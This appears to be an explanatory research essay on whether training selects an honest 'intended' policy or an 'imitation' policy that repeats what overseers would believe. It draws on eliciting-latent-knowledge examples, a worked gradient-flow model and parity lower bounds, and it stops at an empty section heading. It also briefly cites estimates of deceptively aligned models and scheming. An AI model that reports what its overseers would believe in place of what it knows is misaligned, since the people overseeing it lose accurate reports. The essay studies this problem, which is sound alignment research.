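# Slower to learn or less likely to be selected: what learnability results say about imitation and intended behaviour in AI training

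## What "slower to learn" and "less likely to be selected" each claim

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. This is difficult partly because developers can check a system's behaviour on only some inputs, and two systems that behave alike on those inputs may behave very differently on others. Some researchers argue that training will usually produce the worse of two such systems because the better one is "harder to learn". That phrase can refer to several claims that rest on different mathematics, and one can be true while another is false.

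In 2021, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center described a simple case in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*. Developers train a single AI to do some job, such as making money, and also to answer questions about the world, such as why Alice has just wired them $1,000. They train it to answer questions using only those that people can answer reliably. They want a model that reports whatever it knows. If it bought a stock because a month of talks between two companies' executives led it to expect a merger, it should mention both the talks and the merger when asked. Christiano calls this the intended policy, where a policy is a rule for turning inputs into outputs.

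The imitation policy also fits the training data. A model following it predicts what a person would answer and gives that answer, producing whatever its overseers would say or approve. This is a narrower case of Christiano's "instrumental policy", which covers any policy that answers well only because good answers score well in training. The imitation and intended policies give the same answers on the training questions and differ only on questions people would get wrong.

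Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe an AI that guards a diamond. A camera watches the vault, and the AI predicts what the camera will show. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and rigs the camera to keep showing it, and someone asks whether the diamond is still there. The intended policy (their "direct translator") answers no, since the AI had to take the tampering into account to predict the picture. The imitation policy (their "human simulator") works out what a person watching the video would believe, and answers yes.

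### How training arrives at a policy

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training starts from random values and changes them to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels in the training data. Gradient descent does this in small steps. At each step, it computes whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the loss, then adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates that direction from a small random batch of examples at each step, which takes much less computation. The random seed is the number that fixes the program's random choices, chiefly the starting parameters and the order of the examples. Many training set-ups add weight decay, a penalty on the size of the parameters. Weight decay keeps changing the parameters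 after the network fits the data, when the loss alone would barely change them.

A fitting solution is any setting of the parameters that reaches low loss on the training data, or the function that such a setting computes. Both of Christiano's policies are fitting solutions. The training procedure does not refer to the developers' intentions, so if training ends at the intended policy, something else has to explain why.

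### Unreachable, late or rare

With this vocabulary, "the intended policy is harder to learn" splits into three claims.

The strongest claim is that training cannot reach the intended policy within any feasible budget. Mathematicians support such claims with lower bounds, which are proofs that every algorithm of a given kind needs at least a certain number of steps, queries or examples. If such a bound covered the intended policy under the training set-up developers actually use, training would practically never select that policy.

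A weaker claim is that training can reach the intended policy, but later than it reaches imitation. A solution's learning time, T, is the number of training steps or examples it needs to reach a stated accuracy when trained alone, so the claim is that T(intended) is larger than T(imitation). "Trained alone" means trained on labels that only that solution fits. Such labels are easy to get for imitation, since the experimenter can add hard questions with the answers people really give. For the intended policy, the experimenter needs true answers to questions that people get wrong. These are available in a toy problem or a staged test, but not in the situation that worried Christiano, so nobody can measure T(intended) directly there.

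The last claim is that p(intended) is smaller than p(imitation), where p is the selection probability, the chance that a training run of stated length ends at a given kind of solution. The two probabilities need not add up to one, since a run may end at some third policy or at a mixture.

Alignment arguments often pass from the claim about time to the claim about frequency without a separate argument:

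> If T(intended) > T(imitation), then p(intended) < p(imitation).

This is the disputed step. Suppose that imitation takes 10,000 steps to learn and the intended policy takes 30,000, and that the run lasts a million steps, so there is time to learn either. Which policy the network ends up with depends on what happens after it learns imitation, and neither value of T describes that.

Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger set out both possibilities in a 2022 post, *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*. Path dependence is the degree to which the outcome of training depends on what the network learned early on. Where it is high, a feature that the network learns quickly can "screen off" slower ones, because it has already removed most of the loss that would drive their growth. Where it is low, making the network learn A before B does not change the final outcome, perhaps because some late development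 wipes out the early structures anyway. Hebbar and Hubinger stayed mostly agnostic about which picture is right. One reader suggests in a comment that the answer probably varies between training processes, and the authors agree in the thread.

Some theories of selection leave out learning time. One is the "volume hypothesis", which Scherlis and Belrose (2025) set out to test in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. According to this hypothesis, which low-loss solution training reaches depends mainly on how much of parameter space each one occupies. In the strong form, which Scherlis and Belrose think is likely false for real networks, the probability of ending at a solution depends only on its loss and a fixed prior distribution over parameters. T could then still correlate with p, if solutions that occupy little of the space also tend to take longer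 to find, but T would not be the cause.

### What p is a probability over

The probability p is taken over random seeds and orderings of the data. The architecture, the training set, the optimiser and settings such as weight decay stay fixed. Changing any of these fixed choices may change p.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, made the idea precise and measured it. For one architecture and one training set, they typically trained between 10,000 and a million small networks, each from fresh random parameters. They stopped each run at the end of the first epoch (a full pass through the training data) in which the network classified every training example correctly, discarded the runs that never got that far, and counted how often each function appeared. They counted two networks as the same function if they gave the same labels on a fixed test set.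 In Christiano's case, a test set made up only of questions that people answer correctly would therefore lump the intended policy and the imitation policy together, and p would not show which of them training had found.

The definition of selection probability also includes a stopping rule. In some experiments, Mingard and colleagues used "overtraining", continuing for a set number of epochs after the network had stopped making errors. A 2026 experiment by Chou and Hoang, in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, shows how much the choice of stopping rule can matter. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to say whether the sum of five whole numbers was odd or even. A shortcut, checking only whether the largest number was odd or even, gave the right answer on 90 per cent of the training examples. Each run lasted 15,000 epochs and counted as a success if,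 at any of the regular checks, the network got all 2,048 examples right in a set where the shortcut fails. With the stronger of two weight-decay settings, 21 of 30 seeds of a two-layer network succeeded, but 15 of those then fell back to something close to the shortcut and only 6 settled on the true rule. So 70 per cent of the runs reached the true rule at some point, but only 20 per cent kept it. Selection probability, as defined here, concerns where a run ends, so the relevant figure is 20 per cent.

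The disputed step is also trivially true if developers end a run after T(imitation) but before T(intended), because p(intended) will then be small. It is contentious only for runs long enough to reach either policy.

A researcher's confidence is also different from p. In the comments on *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Hubinger gave a roughly 90 per cent chance that endlessly scaling up reinforcement learning in complex environments would eventually produce a deceptively aligned model, one that behaves well in training only because doing so serves some other goal. Hubinger asked readers not to take this figure too seriously, and it reflects uncertainty about how training works. A person could be 90 per cent confident that p is almost exactly one. A company that trains its largest model only once sees a single outcome, which isn't enough to measure a frequency.

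### Ties and loss gaps

So far the two policies have had equal training loss. Christiano and colleagues point out that this depends on the people who label the data. If the labellers never make a mistake, the direct translator and the human simulator behave identically on the training set. The two are then tied, and it is "not obvious which one gradient descent would find". If the labellers do make mistakes, the human simulator reproduces them and the direct translator does not, so imitation has the lower loss. This is a loss gap, meaning a difference in training loss that favours one solution, so there is no tie to break.

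When solutions have equal training loss, the outcome depends on the training procedure's implicit bias, which is its preference among them. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. One rule accepts a string if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones; a stricter rule also requires the brackets to nest properly. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither. All the networks classified new strings of this kind with at least 99 per cent accuracy. When given strings with equal counts in the wrong order, some networks accepted them, others rejected them, and a small group decided by the first symbol alone. Networks with two or three layers could learn either the counting rule or the nesting rule, depending on the seed and the settings, but one-layer networks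 never learned nesting.

So two rules with equal loss are not necessarily equally likely to be selected. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* says the AI will choose between the truth and what the questioner believes "for inscrutable AI reasons" or by flipping a coin. A coin flip would make p = 1/2, but inscrutable reasons could give any value, including zero. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a bias that is easy to understand, a preference for the shortest rule that fits. The intended rule in that paper checks whether two points lie exactly opposite each other on the same cycle of a graph. A simpler rule, which checks only whether they are connected, gives the same answer on every training input, so a learner that prefers short rules can settle on it with perfect training accuracy.

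With a loss gap the reasoning is different, and in a simple model it is exact. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (2026) considers a learner that picks whichever of two rules makes fewer errors on *n* training examples. Let Δ be the margin by which the shortcut rule correlates with the training labels better than the intended rule does. The learner then picks the shortcut with probability at least

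1 − exp(−*n*Δ²/8).

Labels in this model are plus or minus one, so Δ = 0.02 amounts to one percentage point of accuracy. With that difference, the formula guarantees that the shortcut's probability of being selected is at least 39 per cent with 10,000 examples and more than 99 per cent with 100,000. The formula does not include learning time. Christiano made the same point about question answering in a companion post, *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly*. He argued that if developers keep collecting data with occasional mistakes and do nothing clever about them, training will converge on imitation "no matter how good our inductive bias is".

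The theorem assumes a learner that always finds the better of its two rules, but gradient descent may not. In Chou and Hoang's experiment, the true rule was the better one because the shortcut got a tenth of the training examples wrong. Under the weaker weight decay, 23 of 30 two-layer networks with two attention heads reached the true rule at some point, while none of 30 one-layer, one-head networks did.

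Exact ties may also be rare in practice. A reader of Christiano's first post pointed out that most questions can be correctly answered in many different wordings, and a model has to predict which one the human would choose. Imitation then has a small advantage even when every label is true. Christiano agreed that this calls for "something clever", and suggested correcting the model only when its answer is unambiguously worse than another.

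### Running speed is a different matter

Alignment writing also uses a notion of speed that is easy to confuse with learning time. *Deception I ain't got time for that* defines a "speed prior" as a training process's bias towards programs that use less computation. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* lists the usual measures: the number of steps a program takes on an idealised computer, or the size or depth of an equivalent circuit. These all measure running speed, meaning how much computation a trained model uses to produce an answer, rather than how long training took to find the model.

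The two can point in opposite directions. Christiano and colleagues note that the human simulator has to reason through an entire model of human beliefs to answer even one question, while the direct translator might simply look the answer up. On that comparison a preference for fast programs would help the intended policy, including in a case where the intended policy takes longer to learn. (They go on to describe cases in which the comparison comes out the other way.)

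The two quantities are linked in some ways. *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly* notes that a model that must solve a hard optimisation problem whenever it answers a question takes a lot of computation to run and is also slow to train. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) raises another link. A network is weak early in training, so the parameters or computation that a policy saves may matter more then than later. If so, running speed could influence which policy gets established first, though Carlsmith is unsure that the advantages and disadvantages are especially large.

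## A small example in which the slower solution loses or wins

Learning times do not determine which solution training ends at. The model below, invented to illustrate this, has three parameters and can be worked through by hand. Each of its two parts can fit the training data on its own. Depending on the settings, the slower part ends up producing almost none of the output, most of it, or about a fifth.

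The parameters are w, u and v. On every training input the model's output is

c·w + u·v

and the correct output is 1. The number c stays fixed during training and sets how strongly w affects the output. Call c·w the share of the single weight and u·v the share of the product. Any two shares that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly.

Suppose that on some inputs outside the training set, the single weight's contribution changes sign and the product's does not. The output there is −c·w + u·v, which is negative if c·w is larger and positive if u·v is larger. The single weight can stand for the imitation policy and the product for the intended policy, though the arithmetic would be the same with the labels swapped.

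Training lowers the quantity

½(1 − c·w − u·v)² + (λ/2)(w² + u² + v²).

The first term measures the misfit, and the second is weight decay with strength λ. Training starts at w = 0 and u = v = 0.000001 and follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Time t is the number of steps multiplied by the step size, so t = 9 would correspond to 900 steps of size 0.01.

### How fast each part learns alone

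Write r for the remaining error, 1 − c·w − u·v. The parameters then change at these rates:

dw/dt = c·r − λ·w
du/dt = v·r − λ·u
dv/dt = u·r − λ·v

With the single weight alone and no decay, its share is 1 − exp(−c²t). This rises fastest at the start and reaches 90 per cent of the target at t = ln(10)/c², which is 9.2 when c = 0.5.

The product behaves differently because the rate for u contains v and the rate for v contains u. When both are tiny, both barely move (the same multiplication of small numbers can make gradients vanish in deep networks). Since u and v start equal they stay equal, and without decay the product grows at the rate 2·u·v·r, in proportion to its own size. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved this equation for networks with one hidden layer and no nonlinear steps. For a target of 1, the time the product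 needs to grow from b₀ to b is

t = ½ ln[ b(1 − b₀) / (b₀(1 − b)) ].

Here b₀ is 10⁻¹², the square of 0.000001, so the product reaches 90 per cent of the target at t = 14.9. It stays near zero for most of that time, and at t = 10 it still supplies less than a thousandth of the target. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this a "rich-get-richer" property and use it to explain why networks often learn in sudden stages.

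### Trained together without decay

When the two parts train together, they respond to the same error, so any error one part removes no longer drives the other. Without decay, we can find the outcome by dividing one growth rate by the other. When the single weight's share rises by some amount, the logarithm of the product rises by 2/c² times that amount, which is 8 times for c = 0.5. By the time the single weight has covered the whole target, the product has grown by a factor of exp(8), about 3,000, from a trillionth to three billionths. The error is then zero, so both parts stop changing and the single weight keeps practically the whole output however long training continues.

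In this familiar case, the fast solution shuts out the slow one. *The Neural Race Reduction* (2022) describes the same kind of race in larger gated linear networks, where the pathways that learn fastest come to dominate the solution.

Even here, the part that learns faster alone does not always end up supplying more of the output. With c lowered to 0.25 and still no decay, the single weight alone takes until t = 37 to reach 90 per cent, while the product alone takes until t = 15. Yet when the two are trained together, the single weight ends up supplying 81 per cent of the output. By t = 12 it has removed more than half of the error, whereas the product would supply less than 3 per cent of the output by then even if trained alone. In this example, each part's final share depends more on how much error it removes early on than on its learning time.

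### Trained together with decay

Return to c = 0.5 and set λ = 0.01. Training can now come to rest only where the pull of the error balances the pull of decay for every parameter. For the single weight this means c·r = λ·w. For the product, with u = v and neither of them zero, it means r = λ. Putting the second condition into the first gives w = c, and the final values follow:

single weight's share = c²
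product's share = 1 − c² − λ
remaining error = λ

With c = 0.5 and λ = 0.01, the single weight ends with 0.25 and the product with 0.74.

Training takes a long time to get there because it soon comes close to another point where the rates balance, with u and v at zero. At that point the single weight's share is c²/(c² + λ), or 0.96, and the remaining error is 0.038. Training seems to have finished, but the error is larger than λ, so it increases u and v faster than decay shrinks them. Their product doubles about every 12 units of time, but it still supplies less than a millionth of the output at t = 100 and less than 1 per cent at t = 270. It overtakes the single weight at about t = 468, and by t = 1,000 both shares are within half a percentage point of their final values.

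*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) proved that gradient flow with very weak decay follows this two-stage path for a wide class of smooth losses. Grokking is a jump in accuracy on new data long after a network has fitted its training data. The parameters first move almost as they would without decay, until they fit the data. Then, at times of order 1/λ, they drift through the solutions that fit the data, towards ones with smaller parameters. In the example, 1/λ is 100, but the overtaking takes nearly five times that long because the product has to grow from about two billionths.

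### Why decay prefers a mixture

Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared parameters. To supply a share a, the single weight must equal a/c, which adds a²/c² to the penalty. The product uv can supply a share b while adding 2b, if u and v are equal. *Lasso, fractional norm and structured sparse estimation using a Hadamard product parametrization* (2016) gives the general result that penalising the squares of two factors amounts to penalising the absolute size of their product.

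With c = 0.5, fitting the target incurs a penalty of 4 with the single weight alone, 2 with the product alone, and 1.75 when the single weight supplies a quarter of the output and the product supplies the rest. The single weight's penalty per unit of output grows with its share, while the product's stays constant. The total penalty is lowest when a little more output from either part would add the same amount, which happens when the single weight supplies a share of c², here a quarter.

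When no part of a model has an advantage over the others, training divides the output evenly among them. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) reports a linear model with three equally connected weights and one training example whose target is 3. The model quickly fits the example, then moves along the solutions that fit it until each weight is close to 1.

With c raised to 0.9 and λ still at 0.01, the single weight alone can fit the target with a sum of squared weights of 1.23, compared with 2 for the product. The smallest sum for a mixture of the two is 1.19. The single weight keeps a share of 0.81 and the product gets 0.18. The product develops very late, reaching half of its final share only at about t = 5,400.

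| Setting | Single weight alone reaches 90% at | Product alone reaches 90% at | Final share, single weight | Final share, product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.5, λ = 0 | t = 9.2 | t = 14.9 | 1.00 | 0.000000003 |
| c = 0.5, λ = 0.01 | t = 10.6 | t = 15.1 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| c = 0.9, λ = 0.01 | t = 3.0 | t = 15.1 | 0.81 | 0.18 |

The single weight learns faster in every row but loses in the middle one. The winner depends on stopping time, decay and how large each part's parameters must be to produce a given output. With the middle row's settings, the single weight would have the larger share if the run stopped at t = 100. The single weight learns faster whenever c is above about 0.43, but with λ = 0.01 and a long enough run, it ends with the larger share only if c is above about 0.70.

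The strength of decay mostly affects when the overtaking happens. Cutting λ from 0.01 to 0.001 at c = 0.5 postpones it to about t = 4,460 but leaves the final shares almost unchanged, at 0.25 and 0.749. The single weight keeps its lead for good only when λ is exactly zero. With decay, any positive starting values for u and v lead to the same result if the run is long enough, so path dependence, in Hebbar and Hubinger's terms, is low with decay and high without it.

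### What three parameters cannot show

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) value solvable models because they reveal mechanisms to look for in realistic networks. This example does that, and it also disproves any general rule that the faster solution must win. It does not estimate how often a large network would end at either policy. Its starting point is fixed and it has no random data order, so every run with the same settings ends in the same place.

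The parameter sizes are also an assumption. The single weight had to be large when c was 0.5 but could be smaller when c was 0.9. To apply the result to question answering, we would need to know whether an honest answerer or an imitator requires larger parameters in a particular network, and we can't learn that from this example. The two parts are also separate here, whereas the two policies in a language model could share most of their machinery.

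Gradient flow leaves out the effects of finite steps, which can erase an early lead even without weight decay. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, studied networks with several parallel pathways and no weight decay. With small steps, one pathway took over the whole task, as gradient flow predicts. With larger steps, the winning pathway became unstable, and the resulting oscillations moved part of the task to the others. They saw the same change in a small nonlinear network.

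Their theorem on balancing requires pathways more than two layers deep, so it does not cover the product u·v. In the three-parameter model, large steps would work against the product. Gradient descent cannot settle at the 0.25 and 0.74 split with steps above about 1.2, because the loss curves too sharply there. Without decay, it can settle at the solution that uses only the single weight with steps up to 8.

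Real training runs may be too short for decay to matter. *Power Lines* (2025) expresses the timescale of weight decay in language-model training as a fraction of the run. In the example, that fraction is 1/λ divided by the length of the run, and the product overtakes only if it is below about 0.21. This threshold depends on the tiny starting values and on plain gradient flow, so it does not apply to a language model, which usually trains with a more complicated optimiser.

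The theory also has gaps. The proof by Boursier and colleagues excludes classification tasks in which a network can separate the training data perfectly, because without weight decay the network's parameters would grow without limit. Saxe and colleagues found that their formula for the product also roughly matched a nonlinear network on one task, but they expected the match to depend on the problem.

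The example's largest omission is the search for a solution, since both parts exist from the start. The product only has to grow, which takes about one and a half times as long as it does for the single weight at c = 0.5. A real network has to find the computation that a policy needs among an enormous number of others, and the example gives no upper bound on how long that search could take.

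## What lower bounds for gradient-based learning prove

Lower bounds concern the search for a solution, which the three-parameter model left out. For some targets, they show that no algorithm of a certain kind can succeed in a feasible number of steps, even when a suitable network exists and another algorithm would find the answer quickly.

The standard example is parity. An input is n bits, each +1 or −1, and its label is the product of the bits in a secret set S of positions. This product, called the parity of S, is −1 if an odd number of those bits are −1, and +1 otherwise. The learner sees random inputs with their labels and has to predict the labels of new inputs.

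This is easy for a learner that can use each example separately. Each labelled example gives one linear equation about which positions belong to S, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. A little over n examples are usually enough to solve for S by Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for simultaneous equations. So the examples contain enough information to find S, and the difficulty comes from how an algorithm uses them.

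### Learning from averages

Most of these results cover statistical query (SQ) algorithms, which Kearns (1998) defined in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries*. The learner chooses a yes-or-no property of a labelled example, such as "the third bit equals the label", and queries an oracle for how often the property holds. The oracle returns the frequency with an error of at most τ, the tolerance, and the learner never sees an individual example.

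An efficient learner can make only polynomially many queries, meaning that their number grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The tolerance τ can't be too small either, because estimating a frequency to within τ takes about 1/τ² real examples.

Kearns wanted algorithms that would still work when some labels are wrong, and the link to neural networks came later. For each parameter, the gradient of the average loss is the average, over the data, of how fast each example's loss changes as that parameter increases. A step of gradient descent on the full data, computed with limited accuracy, therefore resembles a set of statistical queries, one for each parameter. The resemblance is weaker for SGD, which uses a small batch or even a single example.

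### Why averages barely reveal a parity

On uniformly random inputs, two different parities agree exactly half the time, so they have zero correlation. For example, the parity of bits 1 and 2 agrees with the parity of bits 1 and 3 only when bits 2 and 3 are equal. In general, the bits that two parities share cancel out, so the parities agree only when the bits that belong to just one of the two sets have even parity, which happens half the time. A guess at S that is wrong in one position therefore scores no better than one that is wrong in every position.

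Kearns used this to bound how much a learner can find out from one query. For any fixed query, if S is chosen at random from the 2ⁿ possible sets, the variance of the true answer is at most 1/2ⁿ⁺². With n = 100, the answer typically differs from its average by less than 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, and measuring a frequency that precisely would take about 5 × 10³⁰ examples.

The oracle can therefore answer each query with the average over all parities, and that answer is within the tolerance for nearly every S. After polynomially many such answers, a very large number of parities are still possible. A hypothesis close to one of them differs from each of the others on about half of the inputs.

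### The same argument for gradients

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) applied this reasoning directly to gradients in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*. Let f(x) be the network's output, h(x) the target, and g(x) the list of rates at which the output changes with each parameter. Their argument here takes the loss to be half the squared error.

1. The gradient is the average over inputs of (f(x) − h(x))·g(x).
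2. This splits into the average of f(x)·g(x), which does not depend on the target, minus the average of h(x)·g(x), which does.
3. Each entry in the second average is the correlation between h and one fixed function, gⱼ. The candidate targets are uncorrelated with one another, so the squared correlations of gⱼ with all of them add up to at most the average of gⱼ². (In the same way, an arrow of length 1 cannot point strongly along many perpendicular axes at once.)
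4. For a target chosen at random from a class of |H| candidates, the expected squared correlation is therefore at most the average of gⱼ² divided by |H|.

Adding up over all the parameters gives

variance of the gradient across targets ≤ G²/|H|,

where G² is a bound on the average squared length of g(x). For the class of all parities, |H| is 2ⁿ. With n = 30, the part of the gradient that depends on the target typically has a length of at most G/32,768. The argument makes no assumption about the network's depth or width, so a larger network does not escape it.

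The inequality describes the gradient at a single setting of the parameters. To show that a whole run fails, the proof also assumes that the algorithm receives each gradient with a small error, which can be far smaller than a computer's rounding error. If the error hides the part of the gradient that depends on the target, training follows almost the same path for nearly every target, so it can end at the right one only by luck.

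Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also trained networks with one hidden layer, wide enough to compute any parity of their inputs. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as n grew. At around n = 30, the networks did no better than random guessing in a reasonable time.

### What a small parity costs

If the learner knows that S has k members, there are "n choose k" candidates, a number that grows in proportion to nᵏ when k is fixed. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) compares the resulting lower bound, on the order of nᵏ noisy queries, with the roughly k·log n examples that contain enough information to identify S.

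With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 candidates, and telling them all apart takes at least 15 labels. Raising k to 10 increases the number of candidates more than 500,000-fold, to about 10.3 billion, but raises the minimum number of labels only to 34.

Ordinary networks do learn small parities. Barak and colleagues tested 15 network configurations on parities of two to four bits, with up to 30 input bits and various batch sizes, loss functions and starting distributions. In every combination, at least a fifth of the 25 runs reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps at one or more learning rates. The error usually stayed near 50 per cent for a long time and then fell suddenly.

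Barak and colleagues showed that the gradient contains a weak signal about the relevant bits, which SGD gradually amplifies while the error hardly changes. SGD can therefore learn a three-bit parity, though slowly. These networks were not finding S by random guessing, because some runs would then have succeeded very early, and none did. The time to success also depended much more on the starting weights than on which examples the network saw.

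Larger batches can reduce the number of steps, but the total computation can still be large. In one of their theorems, the number of steps depends on k and the desired accuracy but not on n, while the batch size grows as a power of n that increases with k. A lower bound on the number of steps means little unless it also specifies how accurately each step can measure the gradient.

### What each theorem assumes

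Kearns's theorem is about a class of targets, the parities. It shows that any efficient query algorithm fails on most of them, but which ones are hard may depend on the algorithm. No theorem could show that one particular parity is hard for every algorithm, because an algorithm that always outputs that parity succeeds immediately.

*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) gives one way to extend a lower bound for the class of parities to a single parity. If the starting weights are random and independent, the network treats all input positions alike, so the parity of any particular set of about half the bits is as hard to learn as the parity of a random set of that size. This reasoning does not cover the parity of all n bits, because there is only one such set, but networks fail to learn that parity in practice too.

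*Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) proves a result that includes this case. It covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Training starts from random Gaussian weights and adds Gaussian noise at every step. The loss is minus the average product of output and label, so it is 0 for a useless network and −1 for one that computes the parity. For any large enough fixed S, the loss very probably stays within exp(−|S|/18) of zero, where |S| is the size of S, unless the number of steps or another setting is exponentially large.

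In their proof, the gradient is tiny at almost all parameter settings, so training resembles a random walk that is very unlikely to reach the small regions where the gradient is useful. The constants are loose. For a network with 2,000 inputs and 1,000 hidden units, trained for a million steps with noise of standard deviation 0.01, the theorem applies only if S has about 1,500 members, whereas training in the experiments stalled at around 30 bits. Shoshani and Shamir leave open whether the result holds for ordinary SGD, or for squared loss in networks with more than one hidden unit.

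The lower bound also depends on the input distribution, because its zero correlations come from assuming uniform inputs. Suppose instead that each bit is independently +1 with probability 3/4, so that its average is 1/2. Two parities that differ by swapping one bit for another then have a correlation of 1/4, and a nearly correct guess scores better than a random one.

Batch size and starting weights can also change whether SGD can learn a target. Abbe and Sandon proved that SGD with one example per step can learn anything that some efficient algorithm can learn from examples, including parities, if it starts from a specially built network. Building this network doesn't require knowing the target. The network is designed so that SGD's updates make it run another learning algorithm, such as Gaussian elimination.

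They also proved that this fails with large batches and noisy gradients. For batches of m examples, the error rate is at least

½ − (J/σ)·(1/m + C)^¼.

Here σ is the noise level, J measures how far the gradients would move the network if the labels were random, and C is the average squared correlation between two randomly chosen targets, which is 2⁻ⁿ for parities. When m is very large, the second term almost vanishes and the error stays near one half. When m = 1, the bound is not useful, because a gradient from one example can pass that example's details to the network.

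*Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) proves a lower bound for SGD with one example per step and no added noise. The inputs are lists of d Gaussian random numbers, and the label is a sine wave along a secret direction, a continuous relative of parity. For large enough d, with high probability, a network with one hidden layer makes almost no progress in exp(d^⅓) steps. This number is about 22,000 at d = 1,000 and 485 million at d = 8,000. The result holds even if the hidden units are sine functions, with the same form as the target. It assumes random starting weights, small steps and the same correlation loss that Shoshani and Shamir used.

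The SQ model can also make a problem look harder than it is. In one of Barzilai and Shamir's examples, the label equals one of d input bits, and the learner has to find out which. Their SQ bound, for queries that return whole vectors, predicts that the effort required grows as a power of d, but SGD on a simple, sparsely connected network needs only about log d steps. The SQ model allows the oracle's errors to be as damaging as possible, whereas the random errors in SGD mostly average out.

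An SQ lower bound is good evidence of SGD's limits, but not proof of them. In October 2026, Barzilai's *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* still described it as "strongly believed" that networks used in practice cannot learn parities efficiently.

### A hard target leaves the loss high

*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a problem can be hard to learn even when training does not get trapped in a bad solution. It studies tree tensor networks, which combine their inputs by multiplication along the branches of a tree. These models can compute every parity, so Kearns's theorem applies to them. Yet for every target that such a model can represent, any local minimum whose parameters are as small as possible for the function they compute is also a global minimum. From any worse point, there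 is a path to lower loss along which the loss never rises.

Furman and colleagues suggest that the obstacle is instead a very flat saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some direction. For the parity of n bits, they found such a point at a half-learned solution. Moving a small distance d from it lowers the loss by at most about d^(n/2), ignoring constants. With n = 30 and d = 0.1, that is about 10⁻¹⁵. They do not prove that these saddles account for the whole difficulty.

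In all these cases, the developers would see a loss that does not fall, because the network has found no solution that fits the data. The theorems concern whether training does better than random guessing on the target. They do not rank two solutions that both fit, such as Christiano's intended and imitation policies. If a question-answering model already has low training loss, it has learned something that fits, and we cannot use these theorems to work out which solution it learned.

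### When hardness decides selection

Hardness matters for selection when the intended function is hard to learn and an easier one agrees with it on the training data. In *Provable limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2018) trained a network on 1,000 images of a 13 × 13 grid, with each square randomly black or white, to classify whether the number of black squares was odd or even. The network learned the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Memorising the images fitted the data and was easier than learning the parity of 169 squares. With an unlimited supply of new images, memorising would not have worked, and the loss should have stayed high.

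A variant of the parity problem is closer to the imitation problem. The input has n random bits and an extra bit z, and the true label is the parity of a randomly chosen secret subset of the n bits. During training, z always equals the true label, as people's answers do on questions they get right. Outside training, z is a random bit independent of the label. The imitation policy copies z and the intended policy computes the parity, so both have zero training loss.

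Kearns's argument still applies here. In the training data, z and the label both equal the parity, so any query about an example is a query about the n bits and their parity. A learner can find out almost nothing about the secret set from a limited number of such queries. For large n, the trained model will therefore match the true parity on only about half of the inputs where z is set by a coin flip. The probability that a learner restricted to these queries selects the intended policy is practically zero, however its implicit bias ranks the solutions that fit the training data.

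Giving the intended policy a lower loss would not make it learnable either. If z were wrong on a tenth of the training examples, computing the parity would give a lower loss than copying z, but the learner still could not find the parity. In Chou and Hoang's experiment, by contrast, the true rule depended on only five numbers and could be learned.

If the secret set has three members out of 50, the lower bound no longer rules out the intended policy. Training may still not select it, because copying z already brings the loss to zero. The outcome depends on the training procedure's implicit bias and on whether early learning persists.

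### Whether honest answering is hard in this sense

None of the theorems above is about honest answering. To extend one to Christiano's case, we would need to show that the training procedure cannot find a way to report the information in the model but can find a way to predict what people would say. The proof would have to cover the questions, network and starting weights that developers use. Those weights usually come from earlier training, so the symmetry argument for random starting weights would not apply.

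The comparison with parity also looks weak. A guess at a parity does no better than chance until every position is right, whereas a model that reports its knowledge accurately on some topics answers more questions correctly than one that guesses. In *Provable limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon make a similar point about images. The objects in a picture are correlated with whether it was taken outdoors, which is correlated with whether the top left pixel is sky blue. A random network is likely to compute something slightly correlated with that pixel's colour, so gradient descent has a weak correlation to build on.

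Learning to report that the diamond is gone could be as hard as learning a parity if the model stored that fact as a parity of many internal values, so that no smaller group of them carried any information about it. Such an encoding is less plausible because the model also uses the fact to predict what the camera will show, so it must have learned to read the fact earlier in training. This doesn't show that honest reporting is easy to learn or that training would select it.

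The lower bounds also assume that training provides labels only for the final answer. Supervising intermediate steps or starting with easier problems can make a hard parity function learnable, so a proof about honest answering would also have to rule out both kinds of help.

The claim that learning is delayed by a constant factor is much weaker than any of these theorems, since developers can make up for such a delay by training for longer. In the three-parameter model, making the product's starting value a million times smaller delays it by only about 7 units of time when it trains alone. By contrast, adding 20 input bits to a parity problem multiplies the number of possible secret sets by about a million.

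## How intermediate supervision and earlier training remove the barrier

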